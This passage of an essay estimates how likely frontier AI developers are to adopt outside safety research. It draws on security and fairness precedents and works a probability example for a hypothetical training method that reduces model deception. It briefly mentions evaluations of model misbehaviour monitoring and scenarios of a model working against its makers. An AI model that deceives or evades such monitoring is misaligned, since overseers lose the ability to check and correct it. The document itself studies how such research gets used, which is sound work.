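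Critics say OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says only two of the four organisations appear to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the access is narrower than Altman promised.

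Outside contact can also be risky for employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

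All this makes developers more likely to adopt outside research, but mainly evaluations by the few organisations they have chosen. Other researchers might benefit if one of those organisations uses their tests. An assessment does not oblige a developer to change its model, just as Local Law 144 required employers to measure bias but not to reduce it. OpenAI's arrangements are pilots that run for weeks or months, so they are closer to trials than to lasting use.

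ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes continuing pressure, including a lawsuit in which the state of California accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. If that pressure fades, demand for evaluations may fall too.

### Cases in which developers credit outside work

Developers' own documents confirm that some outside work gets used:

- Anthropic credits METR with several reviews over the past year of its Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models.
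- OpenAI says it worked with METR on an exercise to test its monitoring of models for misbehaviour.
- OpenAI also mentions an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to ITPro.
- Chen and colleagues credit the Stanford technique as the main basis for their agents' work on power-seeking.

The first three cases are evaluations or investigations, and only the last is a method for changing a model. In that case, Anthropic used the method in an experiment on a small model rather than in a product. Public projects that imported fairness toolkits likewise measured problems far more often than they fixed them.

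An adoption rate cannot be calculated from this list, because it includes only work that a developer chose to mention. Only one of the four cases came from the 795 university papers, and other papers may have influenced developers without being credited, so dividing four by 795 to get 0.5% would be misleading.

### Three views of how adoption works

People disagree about what a typical outside project can achieve. The most optimistic view is that developers will readily adopt a method that works and costs little, so almost all the difficulty is in finding one. Contributors to online discussions of AI safety have defended this view because they believe the leaders of these companies privately worry about their own products. One contributor thought a research group could easily give an effective method a 60% chance of adoption by the leading developer.

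No data supports the 60% figure, and the older record counts against it. Facebook's developers ignored almost all of Infer's warnings until the same analysis showed them during code review. Password advice was sound and easy to follow, yet few leading websites followed all of it. The optimists are right that ease of adoption matters, as the memory defences showed, but it was not enough to ensure adoption.

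Pessimists hold that independent research has almost no effect on the major developers. They point out that outsiders can't test their ideas on the strongest models, and that every method a company uses needs staff to maintain it and may slow the model's answers. They also argue that ideas are plentiful and that no theory predicts models' behaviour well enough to show which idea is best, so a company will tend to choose one that its own staff already know. One person who had doubted that developers would use outside methods decided after a conference that they would, if the work was good enough and well communicated.

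The pessimists are roughly right about the typical project, since about nine in ten of the research defences in the memory-safety survey were not in use when the survey was published. But they are wrong about research as a whole, which has changed what some companies do. University work contributed to stack canaries, to cryptographic code in two major browsers and to some of the ideas in Rust. Emails from strangers also got some operators to fix Heartbleed sooner.

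A third group expects adoption to depend on methods that need few resources and on a few willing people inside the company. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a rushed developer where only ten employees take seriously the risk of a model working against its makers. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, assumes that these ten are free to act but have little influence. They can use only measures that take few resources and do not make anyone else's work harder, because colleagues would undo any others. He wants outside researchers to prepare methods that such a team could import. Nanda also advises outside researchers to talk to developers' staff throughout a project, as he says Redwood and METR do. He recommends contacting junior researchers, who have more time than team leaders.

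Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten people having 3% of the company's computing power, but readers replied that this was too generous. Ten people might be 1% of a research staff of 1,000, and one reader with experience at Google thought 0.3% of the computing power was more realistic, though still enough for useful work. The same reader objected that almost anything useful would affect other people's work. A possible exception was a system that checks the company's own use of its models afterwards, so that nobody has to wait for it.

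This third view fits the security record best, since canaries and HACL* both required little work from other programmers, and engineers who worked on the products helped to integrate them. But the fairness record shows that willing insiders are not enough, because many of them had neither official time for the work nor the authority to change a product. The interviews were also mostly with such insiders, so they may overstate how much insiders matter.

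The view is also easy to fit to any outcome in hindsight, because people can nearly always say that a failed method cost too much or lacked support. It is useful only if someone states in advance how much cost a developer will accept and who will do the work.

Insiders have more influence when they can point to a formal company rule, as happened with accessibility at one company. Some frontier developers have comparable rules for dangerous abilities, which specify what the company will do once a model reaches a certain level in tests. Nanda says that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for hacking ability, which created a lot of interest at Google DeepMind in having protections ready before a model reached the dangerous level. An outside method that meets such a requirement has a better chance of being adopted than one whose supporters must first persuade the company that the problem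 exists.

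## Working out an estimate for one research project

Turning a rate such as one in ten into an estimate for a particular project takes several choices and adjustments, which are easiest to follow in an invented example. Suppose three university researchers plan a training method that makes a language model less likely to deceive its users. They will develop it on a small open model and publish the paper with the code. A developer would apply it as an extra round of training, so it would add nothing to the cost of running the finished model. One of the researchers knows someone on the safety staff of a frontier developer.

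The researchers need a question whose answer somebody could check later. They could ask whether at least one frontier developer will, within three years of publication, use the method to train a model it releases. A version that the developer's engineers rewrote would count, since companies also rewrote stack canaries, but a trial that led nowhere would not.

The question covers one developer because the first adoption may not lead to others. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) found stack canaries in every library it examined, but compilers add the canaries to those libraries. Frontier developers each run their own training, so each would have to add the method separately.

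The estimate takes six steps:

1. List the recorded rates, with the level of use and the denominator for each.
2. Choose the rows that most resemble the project.
3. Turn small counts into ranges.
4. Allow for the time available.
5. Adjust for the ways frontier developers differ from the companies in the record.
6. Count only the difference the outside work makes.

### Step 1: List the recorded rates

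| Record | Count or rate | Level of use | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research memory defences by 2013 | 1 of 10 (10%) | Shipped by any company | Promising published defences, most under eight years old |
| The same defences, with later use | 3 of 10 (30%) | Shipped by any company | The same list, over about two decades |
| Tools for detecting timing leaks | Not routine | Internal use | 44 developers of 27 libraries |
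| Password advice | 13% | Full use | 120 leading websites |
| Replacing certificates and keys after Heartbleed | About 9% | Full use | Sites still vulnerable after two days |
| Heartbleed emails | 13 points more than without an email | Partial use | Notified contacts, after eight days |
| Fairness toolkits in applied projects | 20 of 1,096 (1.8%) | Present in public code | Public projects that import a toolkit |
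| Fairness mitigation | 4 of 20 (20%) | Present in public code | Applied projects that import a toolkit |
| Any attempt to fix a fairness problem | 21% | Tried | Survey respondents' teams |
| Readiness to work on attacks on models | 6 of 28 (21%) | Willing to assign staff | Organisations, mostly in security-sensitive fields |
| Any defence against attacks on models, 2020 | 3 of 25 (12%) | In use | Organisations |
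| Any defence against attacks on models, 2023 | 1 of 21 (5%) | In use | Data scientists and engineers |

There is no row for frontier developers, because nobody has followed a list of outside methods to see which ones they used.

### Step 2: Choose the closest rows

The choice of row should depend first on the last two columns of the table, then on the rates. Most rows are a poor match for the deception project. The password and Heartbleed rows concern advice a company can follow without adopting anything new. The 1.8% depends on how many students and researchers post code. The two bottom rows cover companies with any defence at all, while the project offers one particular method.

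Three rows fit the project better. Fairness mitigation resembles it because it changes a model or its decisions, and a team can do without it. This row covers only the last part of adoption, from having the software to using it. The closest figure for the earlier part is the share of organisations ready to assign staff to a new kind of threat. Kumar and colleagues add that all six that were ready were large organisations or government bodies.

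The third useful row covers research memory defences. It shows whether any company shipped the published methods in a product, which is nearly the question here. Memory defences are less similar to the project than fairness mitigation is, so this row serves as a check on the final answer.

### Step 3: Turn a small count into a range

Mitigation appeared in 4 of 20 projects, but the true rate among such projects need not be 20%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding exactly 4 in a sample of 20 is

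4,845 × p⁴ × (1 − p)¹⁶

where 4,845 is the number of ways to choose 4 projects from 20. The result is 22% if p is 20%, 9% if p is 10%, and 3% if p is 40%. A true rate of 10% is therefore less plausible than 20%, but far from ruled out.

To turn these figures into probabilities for p itself, we need a prior, a statement of how likely each rate seemed before anyone saw the data. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Combining it with the data gives a beta distribution, in this case Beta(5, 17). Its mean is

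(4 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = 5/22, or about 23%

With s successes in n cases, the mean is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2), as if we had seen one extra success and one extra failure. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from 9.9% to 38.4%.

The same distribution predicts further cases. The chance that none of the next five similar projects would use mitigation is

17/22 × 18/23 × 19/24 × 20/25 × 21/26 = 31%

Each fraction is the chance of another failure, given the failures before it. If we knew the rate was exactly 5/22, the answer would be 28%. Uncertainty about the rate makes a run of failures more likely, because the true rate may be lower than 5/22. Statisticians call this a beta-binomial calculation.

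The prior matters more as the sample gets smaller. For the single success among ten memory defences, the uniform prior gives a mean of 2/12, or 17%, well above the observed 10%, and a 90% range from about 3% to 36%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, adds only half a success and half a failure, which lowers the mean to 14%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives the formula for the resulting interval. For mitigation, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 21% and a 90% range of about 9% to 37%, so the choice of prior makes little difference there.

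The textbook "plus or minus" formula works poorly for small samples. For 1 success in a sample of 10, it gives a 90% interval from −6% to 26%, even though a rate cannot be negative. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) shows that with samples of 20, the formula's 95% intervals contain the true rate only 85.1% of the time on average. According to *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021), the usual recommendation for small samples is the Jeffreys interval or Wilson's formula.

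None of these calculations corrects for a biased sample. Cannavale and colleagues note that their search could not find teams that wrote their own fairness code instead of importing a toolkit. More importantly, the 23% applies only to projects that had already imported a toolkit. For the deception project, it is the chance that a developer's team that has tried the method will go on to use it. Applying the 23% to a newly published paper would mean assuming that a team was certain to try the method.

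### Step 4: Allow for the time available

A method may be used eventually but too late for the question. Let p now be the chance that a developer ever uses the method, and m the median lag among methods that do get used. If adoption proceeds at a constant rate, half of the eventual adoptions happen within m years, half of the remainder in the next m years, and so on. The chance of use within T years is then

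p × (1 − 2^(−T/m))

For example, with an eventual chance of 20% and a median lag of two years, the chance within a three-year limit is 20% × (1 − 2^(−1.5)) = 13%. With a median lag of ten years, it is 4%. The table uses the same 20% throughout, and all the inputs are invented.

| Median lag | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| 4 years | 3% | 8% | 16% |
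| 8 years | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 10 years | 1% | 4% | 10% |

The record is little help in choosing m. Canaries took about eight years to reach the main GCC compiler, while part of HACL* was in Firefox in the year of its main paper. The researchers use four years, an invented figure between the two. Developers release models often, so they have frequent chances to adopt a new training method, but their engineers still have to notice it and test it at full scale.

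Assuming a constant rate overstates the chance of early use, because a developer can hardly read a paper, test the method and release a model trained with it in the first few weeks. If these steps take at least a year, one can replace T with T − 1 and count the median lag from the end of that year. In the two-year example, the chance of use within three years then falls from 13% to 10%.

Some recorded rates already include a time limit. The 10% rate for memory defences is the chance that a defence is used within several years. Treating it as the chance of eventual use and then applying the formula would count the delay twice.

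### Step 5: Adjust for frontier developers

The researchers now need starting figures for the chance that a developer tries the method and the chance that it uses the method after a trial. They set the first at 20%, an invented figure close to the 21% of organisations that were ready to assign staff. They use the 23% for the second.

The safest method is to adjust the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A chance of 20% is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Tripling the odds gives 0.75, which converts back to a chance of 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 43%. Tripling the chance itself would give 60%, and tripling a chance of 40% would give an impossible 120%.

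The evidence gives the direction of each adjustment, but all the factors in this table are invented.

| Stage | Reason for the adjustment | Factor on the odds | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Starting figure | – | 20% |
| Trial | Safety staff already study deception and can test some methods in a day | × 3 | 43% |
| Trial | One of the researchers knows a member of that staff | × 1.5 | 53% |
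| Use after a trial | Starting figure | – | 23% |
| Use after a trial | Results on a small model may not hold on a large one | × 0.7 | 17% |
| Use after a trial | Developers can generate similar methods with their own AI agents | × 0.6 | 11% |
| Use after a trial | A second developer may also try the method | × 1.5 | 16% |

The largest factor, the tripling for safety staff, has some support in the survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues. Organisations had more protective measures if they had used AI models in production for longer or thought an attack more likely. Frontier developers fit both descriptions. Company size made no statistically significant difference, so the researchers should not add another factor for the developers' size.

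The last factor would be larger if developers' decisions were less closely related.

The chance of eventual use is the product of the two adjusted chances, 53% × 16%, or about 8%. With a median lag of four years, 41% of eventual adoptions happen within three years, so the chance of use by then is 3.4%. The adjustments together raise this figure from 1.8%, because the increase in the chance of a trial outweighs the decrease in the chance of use after one.

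### Step 6: Count only the difference the work makes

The developer might have solved the problem without the paper. If it would have found an equivalent method a year later, the outside work added only that one year of use. Suppose such a method stays in use for five years before something better replaces it. The researchers consider three possibilities, again with invented figures.

| What the developer would have done without the paper | Chance | Years gained |
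|---|---|---|
| It already had an equivalent method | 20% | 0 |
| It would have found one a year later | 50% | 1 |
| It would not have found one in those five years | 30% | 5 |

The average gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2 years out of a possible five, so the counterfactual effect is 40% of the apparent one. Multiplying the 3.4% chance of use by two years gives an expected gain of 0.067 years, or about 24 days of protection at one developer. Crediting the paper with all five years would give 61 days.

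The only measured figure to compare with the 40% comes from the Heartbleed experiment, in which about a third of the contacts who acted within eight days of being emailed did so because of the email.

The chances in this table should describe a developer that adopts the method, which may differ from a typical developer. Companies are most likely to adopt a solution to a problem they are already working on, but they would probably have found their own solution fairly soon. A method for a problem that nobody at the company is working on could bring a larger gain if it were used, but is less likely to be used. An estimate that combines the high chance of use from the first kind of project with the large gain from the second will be too high.

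### How the answer moves with each input

Each row below changes one input and holds the others fixed. The range for use after a trial is the 90% range from step 3, with the same adjustments as before. The other ranges are invented.

| Input | Central figure | Lower and higher figures | Use within three years | Expected days gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a trial | 53% | 20% to 80% | 1.3% to 5.1% | 9 to 37 |
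| Chance of use after a trial | 16% | 6% to 28% | 1.4% to 6.1% | 10 to 44 |
| Median lag | 4 years | 10 years to 2 years | 1.6% to 5.4% | 11 to 39 |
| Years gained | 2 | 1 to 5 | 3.4% | 12 to 61 |

Each of the four inputs can change the expected gain by a factor of about four or five across its range, so none dominates. Only the chance of use after a trial is based on a count, and that count covers 20 projects, which is too few to settle much. More data on fairness toolkits would still leave the other three inputs as guesses.

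If every input took its less favourable value, the chance of use within three years would be 0.2% and the expected gain about one day. If every input took its most favourable value, the chance would be 15% and the gain almost nine months. Such combinations are unlikely unless the same mistake affects several inputs, as it might if the researchers were biased towards their own idea.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

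A well-known objection to estimates of this kind is that if someone lists enough stages, guesses a chance for each and multiplies them, the result will be small whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, called this *the multiple stage fallacy*. His main example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total chance of 1 in 64, or less than 2%. After Trump had passed four of the six, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

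Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that the low initial forecast may have been reasonable, since many people were surprised by the result. It places the error in the estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has passed four hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the chance of passing the fifth should be higher than 50%.

The same mistake is easy to make with uptake. In the invented record of 100 published methods, developers tried 12 and shipped 5 of those. The share shipped is 5%, but multiplying 12% by 5% gives 0.6%. The second figure has to be the share of tried methods that shipped, which is 5 out of 12, or 42%.

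Using conditional probabilities does not remove every problem. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* describes the objection that people tend to choose middling probabilities and that a motivated sceptic can keep adding stages. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to just 11%, even though each looks likely. Jeff Kaufman wrote the post after Yudkowsky criticised one of Kaufman's staged estimates, and he agrees that people can misuse the method.

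A stage may also be optional. A developer's engineer could read the deception paper, take the idea and write a new version without running the group's code. The estimate should include that route, but a hopeful researcher can always think of more, and adding them freely leads to the opposite error, which *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. Five independent routes with a 15% chance each would give a 56% chance that at least one succeeds.

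Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one is conditional on the stages before it and every stage is necessary. The result should be compared with a rate for the whole path, and the researchers kept the memory defences in reserve for that purpose. Assuming those defences were typically seven years old at the time of the survey, the lag formula converts their rate of one in ten into 5% within three years if the median lag is eight years, or 6% if it is four. Starting from the 17% that the uniform prior gives, the figures would be 8% and 10%.

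The staged estimate of 3.4% is below all of these. Part of the gap is reasonable, because the survey favoured promising defences. The rest may come from guesses that were too low or routes the researchers left out. They cannot tell how much these errors contribute, so they raise their estimate to about 5% and treat anything from 1% to 15% as plausible. If the method gains two years on average when it is used, the higher estimate raises the expected benefit from 24 days to about 37.

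## Choosing and shaping outside research with the estimate

A project may still be worth doing if there is only a 5% chance that a developer will use its method. That depends on what else the researchers could do in the same time and what else a funder could buy with the same money. Researchers and funders can also change the project to raise that chance.

### Three ways to spend a year

Suppose a researcher can finish one training method a year. She could publish each method and move on, spend a third of her time helping a developer's staff test her methods and fit them into their training process, or take a job at the developer. The second option would leave her time for two methods every three years. The first row of the table uses the 5% chance and two-year gain from the deception project, and the other figures are invented.

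| Option | Methods finished per year | Chance that a developer uses each one | Years gained per method used | Expected gain per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only | 1 | 5% | 2 | 37 days |
| Publish and help with integration | 2/3 | 10% | 2 | 49 days |
| Join the developer | 1 | 30% | 0.5 | 55 days |

For the second option, the expected gain is 2/3 × 10% × 2 = 0.133 years, or 49 days. It beats the first option as long as integration raises the chance of use above 7.5%. In general, for integration to be worthwhile, someone who spends a share f of their time on it has to multiply the chance of use by more than 1 ÷ (1 − f). That is 1.5 for a third of the time and 2 for half. A smaller increase is enough if the last months of research add little to a method, but integration won't help if the method doesn't work without them.

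The researcher can also choose which stage to work on. The deception project had a 53% chance of getting a trial and a 16% chance of being used after a trial. To raise the overall chance of use by half, she could raise the 53% to 80%, which would more than triple the odds of a trial, or raise the 16% to 24%, which would multiply the odds of use after a trial by only 1.7. Her time is therefore probably better spent on what a team needs after a first trial, such as checks for side effects.

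Research is more likely to be used if the researcher joins the developer, because employees know which methods the company already has and can test new ones on its strongest models. The years gained are lower because the company would otherwise have hired someone else, who would have done much of the same work. The figure of 0.5 years is a guess, and at 0.4 the gain from joining falls to 44 days, which is less than the gain from helping with integration.

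The table also counts only one developer. If a third of the outside methods that reach one developer later reach another, the gain from the second option rises to 65 days. An employee's methods can spread too, but only if the company lets her publish them. *Let's have more partial insiders*, a post on LessWrong, lists other constraints on employees, including confidentiality agreements, shares in the company and the awkwardness of criticising colleagues. These constraints matter most for someone who checks a developer's safety claims, because the public has less reason to trust an employee's verdict.

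Many researchers will not have the choice of working inside a frontier AI company. *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* gives a combined total of 6,600 positions at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and calls them highly competitive.

The LessWrong post recommends that a researcher try to gain some of an employee's access without taking the job. She could start by asking a developer to repeat a result from an open model on one of its closed models. For the deception project, that would also test whether results on small models hold on large ones. The post advises against giving up open criticism in return for access. The advice is sensible, but the post doesn't show how often outside researchers get such access.

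### Contact between researchers and practitioners

The second option depends on contact with practitioners, which many security researchers find hard to arrange. *Towards Bridging the Research-Practice Gap* (Haney, Cunningham and Furman, 2024) surveyed 133 researchers who study how people deal with computer security. While 86% of them thought it moderately or extremely important to produce work aimed at practitioners, only 38% often or always did so. When choosing a topic, 44% often or always consulted practitioners or their publications.

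Two-thirds said practitioners had no time to take part in research. When sharing results, 41% met a lack of interest or uptake, and 38% did not know where to present their work. Haney and colleagues compared these answers with an earlier survey of practitioners and found that researchers underestimated practitioners' interest, so part of the difficulty may be finding the right people.

The respondents were probably better connected than most researchers, since 68% had worked as practitioners. About a third believed their research often or always affected practice directly, but the survey did not measure whether it had. The survey also cannot show whether more contact leads to more uptake.

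Academics and people in industry rarely speak at the same events. *Who Shares What?* (Walter, Sauerwein and Woods, 2026) analyzed 9,728 abstracts from four academic and six industry conferences between 2014 and 2022, including two industry conferences on insurance against cyberattacks. Only 5% of academic authors also spoke at an industry event, while 7% of speakers at industry security conferences and 4% of speakers at insurance conferences also spoke at another kind of conference. Papers usually have several authors, so a research group may have better links than these figures for individuals suggest. The study covered only speakers, so it also misses researchers who attend industry events to listen.

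Researchers and companies also want different things from the same work. In *Building Better Connections*, the computer scientist Cappos (2019) writes that academic reviewers reward novelty, while companies want proven software that someone maintains and many others already use. His group gives its systems a new name for each paper so that they seem newer to reviewers, although a company would rather have a new version of something it knows. Of the 45 papers at a 2016 conference on networked systems, seven described a system in production, and five of those seven came from technology companies.

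Cappos also reports that his group needed nine attempts to get its security patches into Git, which most developers use to track changes to code. Four months of integration work may therefore do more good if spread over several years than if done in one block.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 73 randomised trials in which 30 US cities tested changes to their communications with residents. The cities adopted 27% of the changes, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 39%. This is close to the 23% starting chance of use after a trial, which came from only 20 fairness projects. Sending messages to residents is very different from training a language model, but the agreement makes the 23% a little more credible.

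The best predictor of whether a city adopted a change was whether the trial had altered a communication the city already sent instead of creating a new one. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. Cities also favoured changes to existing communications when the messages were electronic and cost nothing extra to send, so DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to organisational inertia. Researchers designing a training method could likewise change a step the developer already runs instead of adding a new one. Infer's success after Facebook moved its warnings into code review fits this advice.

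Fairness researchers have reached a similar view. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, 19 of which proposed tools for a particular application, field or stage of work. Researchers designed many of these tools with their intended users. One group worked with ten practitioners on Farsight, which helps people identify possible harms while they build early versions of a product. Users praised some of the tools, though praise is weaker evidence than continued use.

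Multiplying the chance of use by 1.5 therefore seems achievable for a method that fits an existing process, although none of these studies directly measured the effect of integration work.

### Funding many projects

A funder who supports twenty projects with a 5% chance each can expect one success on average. If the projects are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%.

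In practice, the projects share causes of failure. Several may rely on the same contact at one developer, or every developer may decide that its own AI agents can do this kind of work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that developers lose interest in such methods and all twenty projects fail. Otherwise, each project has a 10% chance. The average chance is still 5% and the expected number of successes is still one, but the chance of at least one success falls to

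0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 44%

If the funder instead supports ten projects in each of two kinds of work with unrelated prospects, the chance rises to 55%. Spreading money across developers, contacts and types of method can therefore help even if it doesn't improve any single project.

Funding many projects can be worth the cost even if most go unused, as long as a few successes are very large. Suppose each project costs $200,000, nine out of ten methods that developers use bring the public $1 million in benefits, and the tenth brings $100 million. The average method in use is then worth $10.9 million, so a project with a 5% chance of being used is worth $545,000 on average. If every method in use were worth only $1 million, the same project would be worth $50,000, a quarter of its cost.

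More than 90% of the value in this example comes from an outcome with a 1 in 200 chance. A funder with twenty projects has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, so most funders who made this sound investment would conclude from their own results that it had failed.

A funder can justify almost any spending by imagining a $100 million success, so it should ask how a method could spread widely enough to produce one. The Update Framework (TUF), which protects software updates from tampering, is a real example of wide adoption. Cappos and his colleagues worked with the Python programming community on it in 2013 and 2014, but Python was still not using it in August 2019. Docker, whose security team had followed the discussions, adopted it first, and Microsoft Azure, Oracle, Cloudflare, IBM and others followed. TUF solved a problem that many companies shared and did not compete on. Frontier AI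 developers also share problems of this kind, but far fewer companies could adopt a solution.

*Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* credits one outside researcher, Owain Evans, with an outsized impact on AI safety and suggests that the right technique might reach the most advanced models within weeks, much faster than most of the recorded lags. Adoption that fast is possible for a method that adds only training data, but a funder should not treat it as the usual case.

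### Reaching developers through someone else

A standards body, regulator, auditor or supplier can bring a method to several companies at once, but each adds a step that can fail. If a method has a 20% chance of entering a standard, and a developer then has a 50% chance of following that standard, the chance that the developer adopts the method this way is 10%. That is twice the direct estimate, though the standard may take more than three years to write.

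**Standards** suit methods that researchers have tested well and can specify precisely. Haney and colleagues note that research on passwords led to a revision of widely used digital identity guidelines, which relieved people of burdens such as frequent password changes. Even so, only 13% of leading websites followed all the research advice on passwords. Only about 16% of the surveyed researchers who produced work for practitioners had shared it through standards documents.

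Standards for frontier AI also have gaps that research could fill. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written plans for managing severe risks. Risk analysis and evaluation had the lowest ceiling, at 39%, and the assessment suggests that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet, in which case a standards body could hardly require them.

**Regulators** are the better route when a company has little reason to pay because the harm falls on others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. In the studies that Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed, practitioners often cited current or expected laws to win support inside their companies. Regulation achieves little when a law requires only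 measurement and is poorly enforced, as with New York City's hiring law.

**Auditors** can use tests, but they have no authority to change how a developer trains its models. A group with a new test for deception could offer it to METR or Apollo Research, which already work with developers. The test would have to be quick. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release.

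Working through **suppliers** suits methods that can be built into a library or service many companies already use, as stack canaries were built into compilers. This works well for reaching companies that buy or adapt models, but less well for getting a new training method adopted at frontier developers, because they run their own training.

### Working only on what companies want

One objection is that research designed for uptake will drift towards what companies already want. Developers prefer methods that cost little and improve their products. A researcher who follows those preferences may do unpaid product development and neglect problems that companies would rather not discuss. Some evidence supports this concern. According to Deng, Balayn and colleagues, practitioners in many studies said that arguments based on profit tended to produce superficial compliance. Some companies adopted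 fairness tools mainly for public relations.

The estimate depends on how much harm a method would prevent as well as on its chance of use. A method with a 40% chance of use that would prevent one unit of harm is expected to prevent 0.4 units. A method with a 5% chance that would prevent 20 units is expected to prevent 1 unit, so it is the better choice. Researchers can choose a problem for the harm that solving it could prevent, and then consider uptake when they decide how to solve it. Many of the barriers a researcher can remove, such as a test that needs data the company lacks, don't depend on which problem the test addresses.

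This answers the objection in principle but only partly in practice. A researcher can hear directly from a developer's staff what they would use, but has to guess what harm a method might prevent. Over several projects, the staff's preferences will tend to have more influence on what the researcher chooses, because they are clearer. As a safeguard, the researcher can write down the problem, and the reason for choosing it, before talking to any developer. A funder can also set aside part of its money for work that developers are unlikely to welcome, such as tests of their public claims, and judge that work by what regulators or the public do with it.

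### Checking later whether anyone used the work

Researchers can easily persuade themselves afterwards that their work had an effect. Haney and colleagues wondered how their respondents knew their own impact. It is safer to decide before publication what will count as an effect. The deception group has already specified the level of use (training a released model) and the date (three years after publication) in its question. It should also record its 5% forecast and the evidence it would accept: a safety report or technical paper in which the developer names the method, published training code that contains it, or written confirmation from an employee.

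Citations, downloads, meetings and invited talks would not count. A written promise would not count either, because it may leave the company free to do something else. The assessment of safety frameworks, for example, found discretionary language and commitments that changed over time.

If the group finds no evidence by the date, it should record "no evidence found" instead of "not used", because a developer may use the method privately. A short message to the developer's staff may settle the question. The group should also ask them whether the company already had something similar, since the estimate of years gained depends on the answer.

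One result is little evidence of whether the 5% estimate was right, and even twenty are weaker evidence than one might expect. The chance of no successes in twenty independent projects is 36% if the true rate is 5%, 82% if it is 1%, and 12% if it is 10%. A funder can learn sooner by also recording which projects developers try. If each project was forecast to have a 53% chance of being tried, developers should try about eleven of the twenty. If they tried only four, the forecast was almost certainly too high, and the funder could correct it long before the three-year results were in.
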